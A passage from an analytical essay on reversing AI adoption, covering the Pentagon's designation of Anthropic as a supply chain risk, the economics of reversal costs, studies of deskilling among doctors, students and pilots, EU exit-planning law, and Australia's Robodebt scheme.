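Hegseth had used two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the designation under one law was retaliation for the company's public criticism (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

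On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute Lin's view that the law in her case required a bad motive. The majority held that the 2018 procurement law does not require one, so Anthropic's ability to restrict what Claude would do was enough to justify the designation. The ruling covers the department and its contractors' work for it, and ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

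Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever. This reasoning applies to any organisation that buys AI, because a customer with its own copy of the current model can still depend on the supplier's decisions about later versions.

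The majority also accepted that the department could make a clean break without examining every contractor's use of Claude, which would have been slow and expensive. The break still required an inventory, so the department had to order its contractors to report where they relied on Anthropic before they could remove anything.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings that favoured the executive. A win for Anthropic would lift the designation, but the department would not have to buy Claude again. Michael has ruled out Anthropic's return, according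 to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*.

In an interview on 20 November, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon used Claude at all. He answered "Not for sort of war activities", and said it was also not used for supply chain work or for the uses that Anthropic refuses to allow, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer does not rule out other uses, so the word "ceased" in October may have been too strong.

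### What the Claude case tests

The department replaced one AI model with others, so its experience is good evidence about how long that takes and how users behave, but it gives little evidence about withdrawing AI altogether. Substitutes were readily available. *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official as saying that rival models were "just behind" Claude for specialised government work, and three rivals already had agreements for unclassified systems. If the department had given up language models entirely, it would have needed enough analysts and programmers to do all of Claude's work by hand, and the return to Excel suggests that this would have been much slower.

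Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected little disruption from the ban because no part of its work depended on a single supplier. Having several suppliers protects an organisation against losing one of them, but much less against a law, a shared security flaw or a loss of public trust that forces it to stop using all of its models at once.

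### Why going back needs a bigger reason

The department gave up Claude over its terms of use, at a time when many users thought it was the best model they could get. A slightly better or cheaper model would probably not have been enough to make it leave. Economists have a general explanation for why organisations keep systems they would no longer choose.

Suppose that nothing is uncertain, that adopting an AI system costs €2 million once, and that the organisation discounts future money at 5% a year. Adoption is worthwhile if it brings a lasting gain of more than 0.05 × 2 = €0.1 million a year. Once the organisation has let its staff go and rebuilt its software around the system, going back would cost €12 million. Going back is then worthwhile only if staying with the system loses more than 0.05 × 12 = €0.6 million a year.

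Leaving things as they are is the cheapest course when the result is between a gain of €0.1 million and a loss of €0.6 million a year. An organisation that expected to gain €0.2 million a year but now loses €0.5 million should therefore keep the system, even though it would not adopt it today.

Uncertainty widens this range, as Avinash Dixit showed in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989). He studied a firm that can pay to enter or leave a market while the price of its product moves at random. If the price were certain to stay the same, the firm would enter as soon as the price covered running costs plus interest on the cost of entry. When the price is random, the firm waits for a higher price before entering and accepts larger losses before leaving. Dixit found that the effect was significant even when entry and exit costs were small.

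The organisation waits because it may learn that it doesn't need to pay for the reversal. Suppose the AI system now loses €0.8 million a year. In a year the organisation will find out whether the annual loss will settle at €1.4 million or €0.2 million, which are equally likely. Keeping the system forever would cost 0.8 / 0.05 = €16 million on average, so paying €12 million to reverse now looks sensible.

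If the organisation waits, it loses €0.8 million during the year. It then either pays the €12 million or accepts the smaller loss, which is worth 0.2 / 0.05 = €4 million. In today's money the expected cost is

(0.8 + ½ × 12 + ½ × 4) / 1.05 ≈ €8.4 million.

Waiting is therefore €3.6 million cheaper than reversing now. A shift of €0.6 million up or down after a year moves both thresholds a long way.

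| Decision | No uncertainty | Result may shift by €0.6 million after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt if the yearly gain is above | €0.1 million | About €0.65 million |
| Reverse if the yearly loss is above | €0.6 million | About €1.15 million |

The agency that put off replacing Claude in the hope of a settlement was making this kind of bet, since a settlement would have saved it the cost.

The calculation assumes that the reversal cost stays the same while the organisation waits. If former staff take other jobs and the cost rises to €20 million by next year, waiting will cost about €12.2 million on average, and the organisation should reverse at once. The calculation also includes only the organisation's own losses. If half of the damage falls on customers who cannot claim it back, the organisation will keep the system until the total damage reaches €1.2 million a year, even without uncertainty.

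### Companies that hired people again

Two companies that had given customer service work to AI later turned back to people. They did so on very different terms.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank admitted that the jobs had not been redundant and apologised. The affected workers could keep their jobs, move to another role at the bank or leave.

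The reversal came close to restoring the previous state exactly, and it was cheap because it happened within weeks. If a union had not challenged the figures, the bank might have discovered its mistake much later.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. The new agents would work remotely, in an arrangement he compared to Uber's, and he hoped to attract students and people in rural areas.

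Klarna kept the AI assistant, so it returned only part of the work to people. It was also recruiting new people instead of offering the earlier agents their work back, so the change did more for customers than for those agents. Counting such cases as "rehiring" hides this difference. Figures on rehiring should show how many of the same people came back, and whether their pay, hours and contracts were as good as before.

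### An outage as a test of fallbacks

An outage leaves an organisation no time to prepare, unlike a planned withdrawal, which allows months. On 20 October 2025 a fault disrupted the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider that hosts many other companies' websites and AI products. Amazon traced the fault to a bug in the software that manages internet addresses for one of its databases. The bug deleted the database's address, so other programs couldn't find the database.

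Amazon's engineers restored the database in under three hours, but customers had trouble starting new virtual machines in the region for about 14 hours. The system that starts those machines depended on the database, and by the time the database came back, that system had too large a backlog to catch up. A customer whose fallback was to start spare machines in the same region would have been stuck for most of that time.

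Amazon's support centre fell back to another region as designed, but a program that supplies details of customers' accounts then began to return wrong answers, which locked legitimate users out. Amazon had designed the centre to bypass that program if it gave no answer, but had not prepared for wrong answers.

AI systems make this harder, because a faulty model often keeps answering in fluent prose. The insurer's software could easily switch to a second model when the first stops responding, but it can switch when the first starts misjudging claims only if somebody is checking the judgements. The second model may also run in the same cloud region as the first, even though another company sells it.

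### What EU law requires

Two EU laws make some of this preparation compulsory. The Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers. It covers software delivered over the internet, so it probably applies to many hosted AI services. As adopted in 2023, it limits the notice period to two months. After that, the provider normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve data. From January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching.

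These rules mostly help with moving data. An insurer could take its claim records to a new provider in a common format, but the old provider may hold back its own trade secrets, which would usually include the model's weights. Only providers of basic infrastructure, such as storage and computing power, have to help the customer reach similar performance elsewhere, and the law does not ensure that a similar model exists.

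The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm must have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function, so that it can leave without disrupting its business or harming its clients. It must document its exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or bring them in-house. The contract must require the old provider to continue the service during a transition period.

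DORA requires more than the Data Act because it covers the firm's own readiness as well as the provider's duties. But a bank could comply by arranging to switch to another company's model. It would then be ready for the kind of change the Pentagon made, yet it might still have no plan for doing the work without AI.

### Signs that an exit plan would fail

Some weaknesses are visible to an auditor who has never seen the plan in use.

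- The list of systems that call the model is shorter than the list in the provider's access logs.
- The plan names a substitute, but nobody has tried it on real work.
- The substitute needs the same cloud region, login service or underlying model as the system it is meant to replace.
- The timetable allows weeks for an approval that normally takes a year.
- The plan relies on people who have left, or who have not done the work unaided for so long that they may have lost the skill.
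- Managers let deadlines slip without penalty, so users assume that the order will lapse.

The insurer could learn the rest from a drill in which it blocks its model for one working day and counts the claims that staff settle without it. Suppose 2,000 claims arrive and staff settle 900. The backlog would grow by 1,100 claims a day, reaching 5,500 after a five-day outage. If the restored system can handle 2,400 claims a day, the backlog would shrink by only 400 a day, and customers would wait longer than usual for almost three more working weeks.

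## Rebuilding skills lost to AI use

A plan to hand work back from AI to people can succeed only if they are able to do it. After several years of AI use, some of them will be out of practice and others will never have learned the work. People call both problems deskilling, although only the first group has lost a skill.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software can now draw a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp.

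A doctor who did thousands of colonoscopies before AI began marking polyps on the screen may have become worse at finding them without it. To recover the skill, she needs to do cases without the AI and get feedback on what she missed. A younger doctor who trained with the AI may never have learned to search without it, so he needs the supervised training he missed, which can take years. If every doctor who could search unaided has retired, nobody can supervise him. The profession would then have to relearn the skill from manuals, recordings and its own mistakes, without the knowledge that nobody wrote down, before it could train anyone else.

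A rusty expert and an untrained novice can get the same poor score on an unaided test. The expert will probably improve faster with practice, so a manager deciding which kind of help to pay for has to test people more than once.

### Experienced doctors who used AI on some days

The best-known evidence that AI weakens an existing skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. After the centres introduced detection software in late 2021, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

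The team compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The plausible range for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, which suggests that doctors were mostly missing less dangerous ones, but advanced adenomas were rare in both periods.

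The doctors were not randomly assigned to a group that never used AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Busier doctors may have had less time to look. He also doubted that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. An eye-tracking study fits his suggestion, because it found that doctors' eyes travelled less when they used such software. A doctor who has got used to waiting for the software to draw a box around a polyp could probably break that habit faster than she could relearn what a flat polyp looks like.

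Budzyń and colleagues couldn't tell how long the effect lasts, because the doctors were still using AI on other days. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed studies of AI and diagnosis up to August 2026 and concluded that they do not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

### After the software was removed

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had each doctor work without AI software, then with it, then without it again. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. The team measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

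| Doctors | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on. Their average was higher after its removal than at the start, mostly because the three doctors who had initially found the fewest polyps did very few examinations in the last phase. Once the team allowed for differences between doctors, the results after removal were about the same as at the start. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed throughout. Some individual doctors improved, but six of the thirteen did worse at the end than at the start.

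This is reassuring, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a change from 30% to 35% requires almost 1,400 examinations in each phase, and the experienced doctors did a little over 1,000. The others did 476 after the AI was removed, and three of them did only 14, 17 and 25.

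Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been temporary and would have disappeared after the software was withdrawn. That is possible, but they did not test anyone unaided during the months of AI use, so they can't tell whether skills declined and recovered or never declined at all. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, and may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. For the less experienced doctors, almost a year and a half passed between the first phase and the last, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

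### Students, programmers and pilots

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence that AI can stop people from learning something in the first place. For *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues ran four 90-minute maths sessions with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some students practised with a plain version of GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, and some without AI. Compared with students who had no AI, those who used the plain version scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on an exam they then took without it. The version with hints largely avoided this harm.

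In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers use a software library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did not finish the programming task significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for the others. People who asked the assistant to explain ideas scored higher than those who let it write the code.

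The researchers in both experiments tested participants soon after the task and did not follow them through a later period of unaided practice. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* that short experiments in general do not show whether the effects become lasting losses. A student who did badly on an exam might have caught up after a week of ordinary homework.

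Airline pilots used automation long before recent AI tools appeared. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Schooler and two colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation removed. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. The researchers did not retrain the pilots and test them again.

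| Study | People | Unaided performance | Tested again after a period without the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced doctors | Adenoma detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 doctors | No clear change | Yes |
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 students | 17% lower with plain GPT-4 than without AI | No |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | 50% with AI, 67% without | No |
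| Casner, Schooler and colleagues | 16 pilots | Hand flying mostly intact, navigation weaker | No |

### How people relearn

Relearning is usually quicker than learning. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in the 1880s by memorising lists of syllables, waiting until he had forgotten them, and memorising them again. He measured the "savings", the share of the original effort he no longer needed. If a clerk took 20 hours to learn a procedure and 8 hours to relearn it, the savings would be (20 − 8)/20, or 60%. A novice has no savings and would need the full 20 hours.

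Some knowledge also survives for decades without practice. In 1984 Harry Bahrick published tests of more than 700 people who had studied Spanish at school or college, some of them 50 years earlier. They forgot a lot in the first few years, but much of what they still knew after that lasted about 25 more years. How much people keep depends on the task. A 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that cognitive skills fade more than physical ones, which matches what happened to the pilots.

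The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has since tried to bring back unaided practice. In 2013 it recommended that airlines have pilots fly by hand more often when workload is low, and it issued further advice in 2017. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) treats this as a practice policy already in use, but issuing advice doesn't show that pilots regained their skills. Hand flying was also the skill that held up best in the simulator, so pilots would need to practise navigating without the map display too.

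### Why a workforce may not go back

People who could relearn a skill may choose not to if they would do better using AI in the meantime. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model of a large group of workers.

Each worker has a skill *s* between 0 and 1. A worker earns *s* without AI and *b* with it, and *b* is the same for everyone. A full expert earns 1 without AI, so if *b* is 0.6, AI-assisted work is worth 60% of an expert's unassisted work.

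Skill changes with use. If λ is the speed of that change, then

without AI: d*s*/d*t* = λ(1 − *s*), and with AI: d*s*/d*t* = −λ*s*.

In each short period, a worker who doesn't use AI closes a fixed share of the gap between their current skill and full skill, while a worker who uses AI loses a fixed share of their current skill.

Occasionally, each worker compares earnings with a randomly chosen colleague and may copy that colleague's way of working. The chance of copying is ½ plus β/2 times the difference in earnings, where β measures how much earnings matter. Lambiotte sets β at 0.8. An AI user earning 0.6 who meets an expert earning 1 has a 0.66 chance of giving up AI. But the AI user doesn't gain the expert's skill by copying her way of working, and may earn almost nothing at first.

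Suppose everyone is an expert and one person tries AI. The experts each earn 1 and the AI user earns *b*, so AI use spreads only if *b* is above 1.

Suppose everyone relies on AI and has lost all skill, and one worker, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, tries to go without it. The holdout's skill after time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which starts at zero and rises for as long as the person works unaided. Other workers are more likely to copy a holdout who earns more than they do, and a holdout who earns less is more likely to go back to AI. Unaided work spreads if each holdout wins over more than one AI user, on average, before going back. Lambiotte shows that this happens when a holdout's average skill, over the whole time spent without AI, is greater than *b*.

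That average depends on a race between relearning and giving up. Let λ_R be the rate at which workers reconsider, and let ρ = 2λ/λ_R. A high ρ means that skill changes quickly compared with how often people switch. If earnings have very little influence on copying (weak selection), a holdout gives up at the constant rate λ_R/2. The average skill is then

λ / (λ + λ_R/2) = ρ / (1 + ρ).

In Lambiotte's main case, ρ is 0.4. If workers reconsider once a week, skill takes about five weeks to adjust, but a typical holdout gives up after two. The formula gives a threshold of 0.4/1.4, or 0.29. When β is 0.8, the least skilled holdouts give up first, so those who remain are more skilled on average, which raises the threshold to 0.32. In simulations with 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users, unaided work stopped spreading when *b* was between 0.30 and 0.34.

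Experts adopt AI when *b* rises above 1, but a dependent workforce drops it only when *b* falls below about 0.32. Between those values, either way of working can persist. An organisation's reversal cost can keep a system in place over a similar range of losses, but for these workers the cost is the earnings each person gives up while relearning.

### Relearning, erosion and temporary advantages

Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold for return from 0.32 to 0.49, so the workforce would return while AI was still fairly useful. How fast skills erode doesn't affect the threshold, because the holdout starts from zero whether the skill disappeared in a month or in ten years.

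Erosion does affect how easily a workforce becomes dependent. Lambiotte tested this with *b* at 0.6, where both outcomes are possible.

| Speed of erosion compared with relearning | Threshold for return | Share of AI users at the tipping point | How long a temporary advantage must last to lock people in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.32 | 71% | 21 time units |
| Equal | 0.32 | 59% | 16 time units |
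| Double | 0.32 | 48% | 13 time units |

The last column comes from simulations in which workers also choose a way of working at random 2% of the time. The workers start with little AI use. The benefit of AI then jumps to 1.2, perhaps because a supplier cuts its prices, and later falls back to 0.6. When the erosion and relearning speeds were equal, none of the 20 simulated workforces stayed with AI after the higher benefit had lasted 15 time units. After 16 units 30% did, and after 17 all did. If workers reconsider weekly, 16 units is about four months.

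A tool that keeps its users mentally engaged would slow the loss of skills, giving managers more time to notice the problem. Training for people who want to return would raise the threshold.

### Who has to hold the remaining skill

Whether a workforce returns to unaided work depends on who holds the remaining skill, not just on how much is left. Lambiotte compared groups in which 70% of people used AI and the average skill was 0.6. A group returned to unaided work if the people working without AI held enough of the skill, but everyone ended up using AI if the AI users held most of it.

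Two hypothetical firms each have 1,000 workers, of whom 700 use AI. In each firm, 600 workers are full experts and the other 400 have no skill. In the first firm, all 300 workers who don't use AI are experts, along with 300 of the AI users. In the second, only 60 of the workers who don't use AI are experts, along with 540 of the AI users. According to the boundary that Lambiotte fitted to his simulations, the first firm returns to unaided work and the second ends up with everyone using AI.

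Colleagues can see how well a person works without AI only when that person works without it. An expert who uses AI earns the same as any other user, and the expert's unused skill fades. In this example, a person's skill influences the outcome about three times as much when they work unaided as when they use AI. A firm that counts its qualified staff could therefore greatly overestimate its ability to return to working without AI.

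Frigerio and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a closely related model. They also included the possibility that AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce it, because it all looks alike. That loss of value makes it easier to return to working without AI, so AI tools with more varied output can make widespread use harder to reverse. The researchers also found that when people stick with one way of working for a long time, lock-in weakens but the workforce can split into skilled people and people who depend on AI.

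The simplifications in these models matter. The models assume that workers decide for themselves whether to use AI by copying colleagues, but in a real firm a manager may impose AI on everyone or ban it. In the models, nobody retires, and anyone can relearn a skill alone from nothing. Lambiotte's main version also gives experts no advantage in using AI. When he let skill improve AI-assisted work, the range of *b* in which both outcomes are possible shrank, in one case from 0.24 to 0.05.

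### When learning requires existing skill

In a model by Park and colleagues, human capability collapses once AI reaches about 85% of an expert's ability, and recovery takes so long that they call the loss irreversible. Using scores on four professional tests, they estimate that GPT-4 had already reached about 86% in March 2023.

Their equation for human capability *H* is

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*,

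where *D* is the share of work that people hand to AI, α is the speed of learning and β here is the speed of forgetting. If people stop using AI, *D* is zero and only the learning part remains, α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*). The factor *H* + ε expresses an assumption that people need existing skill in order to learn. When *H* is near zero, almost all learning depends on ε, a small allowance for relearning from nothing, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01.

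Lambiotte's rule has no such factor, so a worker with no skill learns fastest. Solving both equations with the same learning speed, 0.05, shows how much this assumption matters.

| Rule for learning | Time to get from no skill to half of full skill |
|---|---|
| Lambiotte's | 14 time units |
| Park's, ε = 0.25 | 29 |
| Park's, ε = 0.10 | 45 |
| Park's, ε = 0.01 | 92 |
| Park's, ε = 0 | Never |

Even 92 units is far less than the figure of about 2,000 that Park and colleagues give for this recovery in their supplement. Elsewhere in the paper, they give recovery times between 28 and 78. The larger figure seems to be based on the assumption that learning stays as slow as it is at the start, but in their own equation it speeds up as skill returns. Their claim that a society would need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation therefore looks much too strong, even if one accepts the model.

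The assumption is also doubtful for individuals, since every surgeon and programmer began with no skill and was taught by other people. The assumption makes more sense for a whole trade, where *H* could stand for the number of people able to teach. Park and colleagues come close to this reading when they recommend keeping ε high through training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships. Their model may describe a trade that has lost its teachers, while Lambiotte's may describe a workforce that can still get instruction.

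The data they use can't show which model is right. They report that 38% of pilots failed basic tasks after long use of automation, and treat this as a 38% loss of capability, but the share of pilots who fail doesn't measure how much skill they have lost. Suppose pilots once averaged 85 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 and a pass mark of 65. About 2% would have failed. If the average fell by a fifth, to 68, 38% would fail. Their calculation also assumes that nearly all of these pilots would have passed before they relied on automation.

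Park and colleagues fitted their equation to maths scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using each country's internet adoption as the measure of delegation. With three parameters, the equation accounted for 94.6% of the variation in scores. But internet use rose steadily over those years, so anything else that changed at a similar pace could fit too. Very few pupils had AI to delegate to during that period. PISA also tests different children each time, so a lower score means that later pupils learned less, not that people forgot what they knew. The average score fell by only 5.6%, so it provides no evidence about a collapse.

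Park and colleagues also cite the students who used GPT-4 with hints as a group that "recovered fully". Those students had hardly fallen behind, and Bastani and colleagues did not track anyone's recovery. Park and colleagues do state that the threshold is a hypothesis from their model, and that the evidence does not yet support either the threshold or the irreversibility. Lambiotte's model isn't fitted to data, and neither model measures how dependent any real society is on AI.

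### The supply of future experts

A trade can run out of experts if too few beginners replace those who retire, even if none of the experts loses a skill. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University have looked for early signs of this in American payroll records. In August 2025 their paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their August 2026 update put employment in this group 19% below that of its peers. They did not find widespread displacement of workers in general.

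AI is one explanation, since a company that gives simple programming tasks to a model has less for a junior programmer to do. But interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Some may also have moved junior work abroad. The Stanford team allowed for shocks that affect a whole firm, which answers part of this objection but doesn't rule out that firms short of money stop hiring beginners in these occupations before they dismiss anyone senior.

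The number of jobs is also an incomplete measure of training. A junior programmer who passes every task to an AI assistant has a job but may be learning little, as in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Someone who can't find a first job might learn the trade elsewhere.

If the decline does reduce training, the shortage of experts will appear late. For example, a trade might have 1,000 experts, each of whom trains for eight years and then works for 25. Each year 40 retire and 40 newly trained people replace them. If employers halve their intake of trainees to 20 a year, the number of experts stays at 1,000 for eight years, because people already in training keep qualifying. Then it begins to fall by 20 a year.

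Suppose employers notice in year 10 and go back to taking 40 trainees a year. The number of experts still falls until year 18, when it reaches 800, and stays there. Employers who wait for a shortage of experts before acting are therefore too late to stop it from getting worse. To return to 1,000 experts by year 28, they would have to take 60 trainees a year from year 10, when they have the fewest junior staff and a shrinking number of experts to teach the trainees.

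### Preserving skills and testing the result

Practicing without AI is the most direct way to keep a skill. Park and colleagues simulated rules requiring people to do a fixed share of their work without AI, in a case where AI has 90% of an expert's ability.

| Share of work done unaided under the rule | Capability at the end (full skill = 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
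| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

In the model, the 20% rule preserves 92% more capability, but the baseline is very low, and people who follow the rule still end up with less than a third of full skill. All the doubts about the model also apply to these numbers, but they do suggest that an employer should check whether one AI-free day a week is enough.

Practising on real cases can also harm the people involved. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, a clinic that does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and keeps the software off for 200 of them would miss adenomas in about 16 more patients. Doctors like the experienced Norwegians, who found no more polyps with the software, might miss few or no extra adenomas without it. Other doctors could practise searching on recorded examinations without putting patients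 at risk, but they wouldn't be practising the hand movements.

An insurer can run a drill by blocking its claims model for a day, which shows whether its checklists work and whether enough people know what to do. One day a year is far too little to keep anyone's skill up, so drills can't replace regular practice. They should include the staff who would be on duty in a real failure, because a drill with volunteers will mostly test the people who are still good at the work.

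An organisation can also keep a small group of specialists who always work without AI. On Lambiotte's account, their skill counts for more than the same skill spread among AI users. They can also teach. If each specialist could train three people in two years, and those people could then teach at the same rate, a core of 20 would become 80 after two years, 320 after four and 1,280 after six. A core of 5 would reach the same number only two years later. With no core, the organisation would have to find teachers elsewhere or rediscover the skill.

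A very small core of specialists is risky for other reasons. Two retirements and an illness could remove most of a group of five, and newly trained people may not be good teachers yet. The specialists also need regular ordinary cases, because if they see only the hard ones that AI can't handle, they may lose the routine skills that a beginner has to learn first.

A hospital group could test these options by randomly assigning some departments to one unaided day a week and others to constant AI use. It would measure doctors' unaided performance before introducing the software, every few months during its use, and after several weeks without it. Budzyń and colleagues lacked measurements after removal, and Pedersen and colleagues lacked measurements of unaided performance during use, so neither team could track both loss and recovery in the same doctors.

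If performance recovered within weeks, the hospital could rely on a short refresher course before any planned withdrawal of the AI, and would need stand-in staff only when the AI failed suddenly. If performance stayed down, regular practice would be much more valuable. The hospital should analyse trainees separately and compare them with a group that learns without AI, because a trainee whose score never changes may have missed years of normal improvement.

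## Restoring institutions after their work has been automated

Suppose a benefits office let software decide its claims for five years, and the government now wants people to decide them again. It has hired and retrained caseworkers, but they can do very little. The software's output legally counts as the agency's decision, so none of them has the power to change it. The money for their salaries runs out in June because the rest of the budget goes on software licences. The manual explains how to use a screen that no longer exists, and each claimant's file contains a score, such as 0.83, without any reasons.

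### What has to come back besides staff

A government can restore some parts of an institution by passing a law or moving money. People have to relearn other parts, and the institution has to earn the public's trust.

| Part | What a government can order | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A law that lets officials make and change decisions | Officials who are willing to overrule the software |
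| Budget | Salaries for this year | Enough confidence in next year's money for good people to apply |
| Records | A duty to keep complete files | Reasons for old decisions, which may not exist |
| Procedures | A new manual | Knowing which cases the manual gets wrong |
| Routes of appeal | A tribunal and a deadline | Advisers who know the law, and an agency that changes its practice when it loses |
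| Responsibility | A named official for each decision | Consequences for officials who ignore the law |
| Public trust | An apology | Years of fair treatment |

A minister could announce everything in the middle column within a year, but some of it won't work without what's in the right-hand column. A right of appeal does little for a claimant whose file contains only a score, because she can't dispute reasons that nobody recorded. The office should therefore fix its records before it promises appeals. For old decisions, it may have to ask claimants for their payslips again.

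Australia and the Netherlands have both had to undo automated public decisions on a large scale. Both cases predate today's AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on arithmetic that a clerk could do by hand, and the Dutch tax authority combined an older statistical model with very harsh rules. The cases are still relevant because both governments had most of the repair left to do after they stopped the software.

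### Robodebt

Between about July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's welfare agency divided people's yearly income from tax records evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden A$13,000. If she couldn't explain the difference, the agency decided she owed it money, which it could take from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account.

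The Australian government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, according to Beach (2026), the judge who approved the victims' latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. Claimants could appeal to a tribunal, which rejected averaging in many cases. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the agency kept using averaging on everyone else. Beach considered the lack of a legal basis clear by 2017 at the latest, more than two years before the scheme ended.

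A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later examined the scheme. Its preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), described the tribunal, the ombudsman, the information commissioner and the government's legal services office as ineffective at hindering it. All four existed throughout the scheme, so restoring them to their 2018 condition would have left them just as ineffective.

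Stopping the scheme took one decision, but redress has taken much longer.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | The scheme ends and victims begin a class action |
| June 2021 | A court approves a settlement of about A$112 million |
| August 2022 | The government sets up the Royal Commission |
| July 2023 | The Commission publishes its report |
| September 2024 | Two victims seek to appeal against the 2021 settlement |
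| June 2026 | A court approves a second settlement, with A$475 million more in compensation |
| October 2026 to March 2027 | Expected dates for fixed payments |
| Mid-2028 | Expected date for individually assessed payments |

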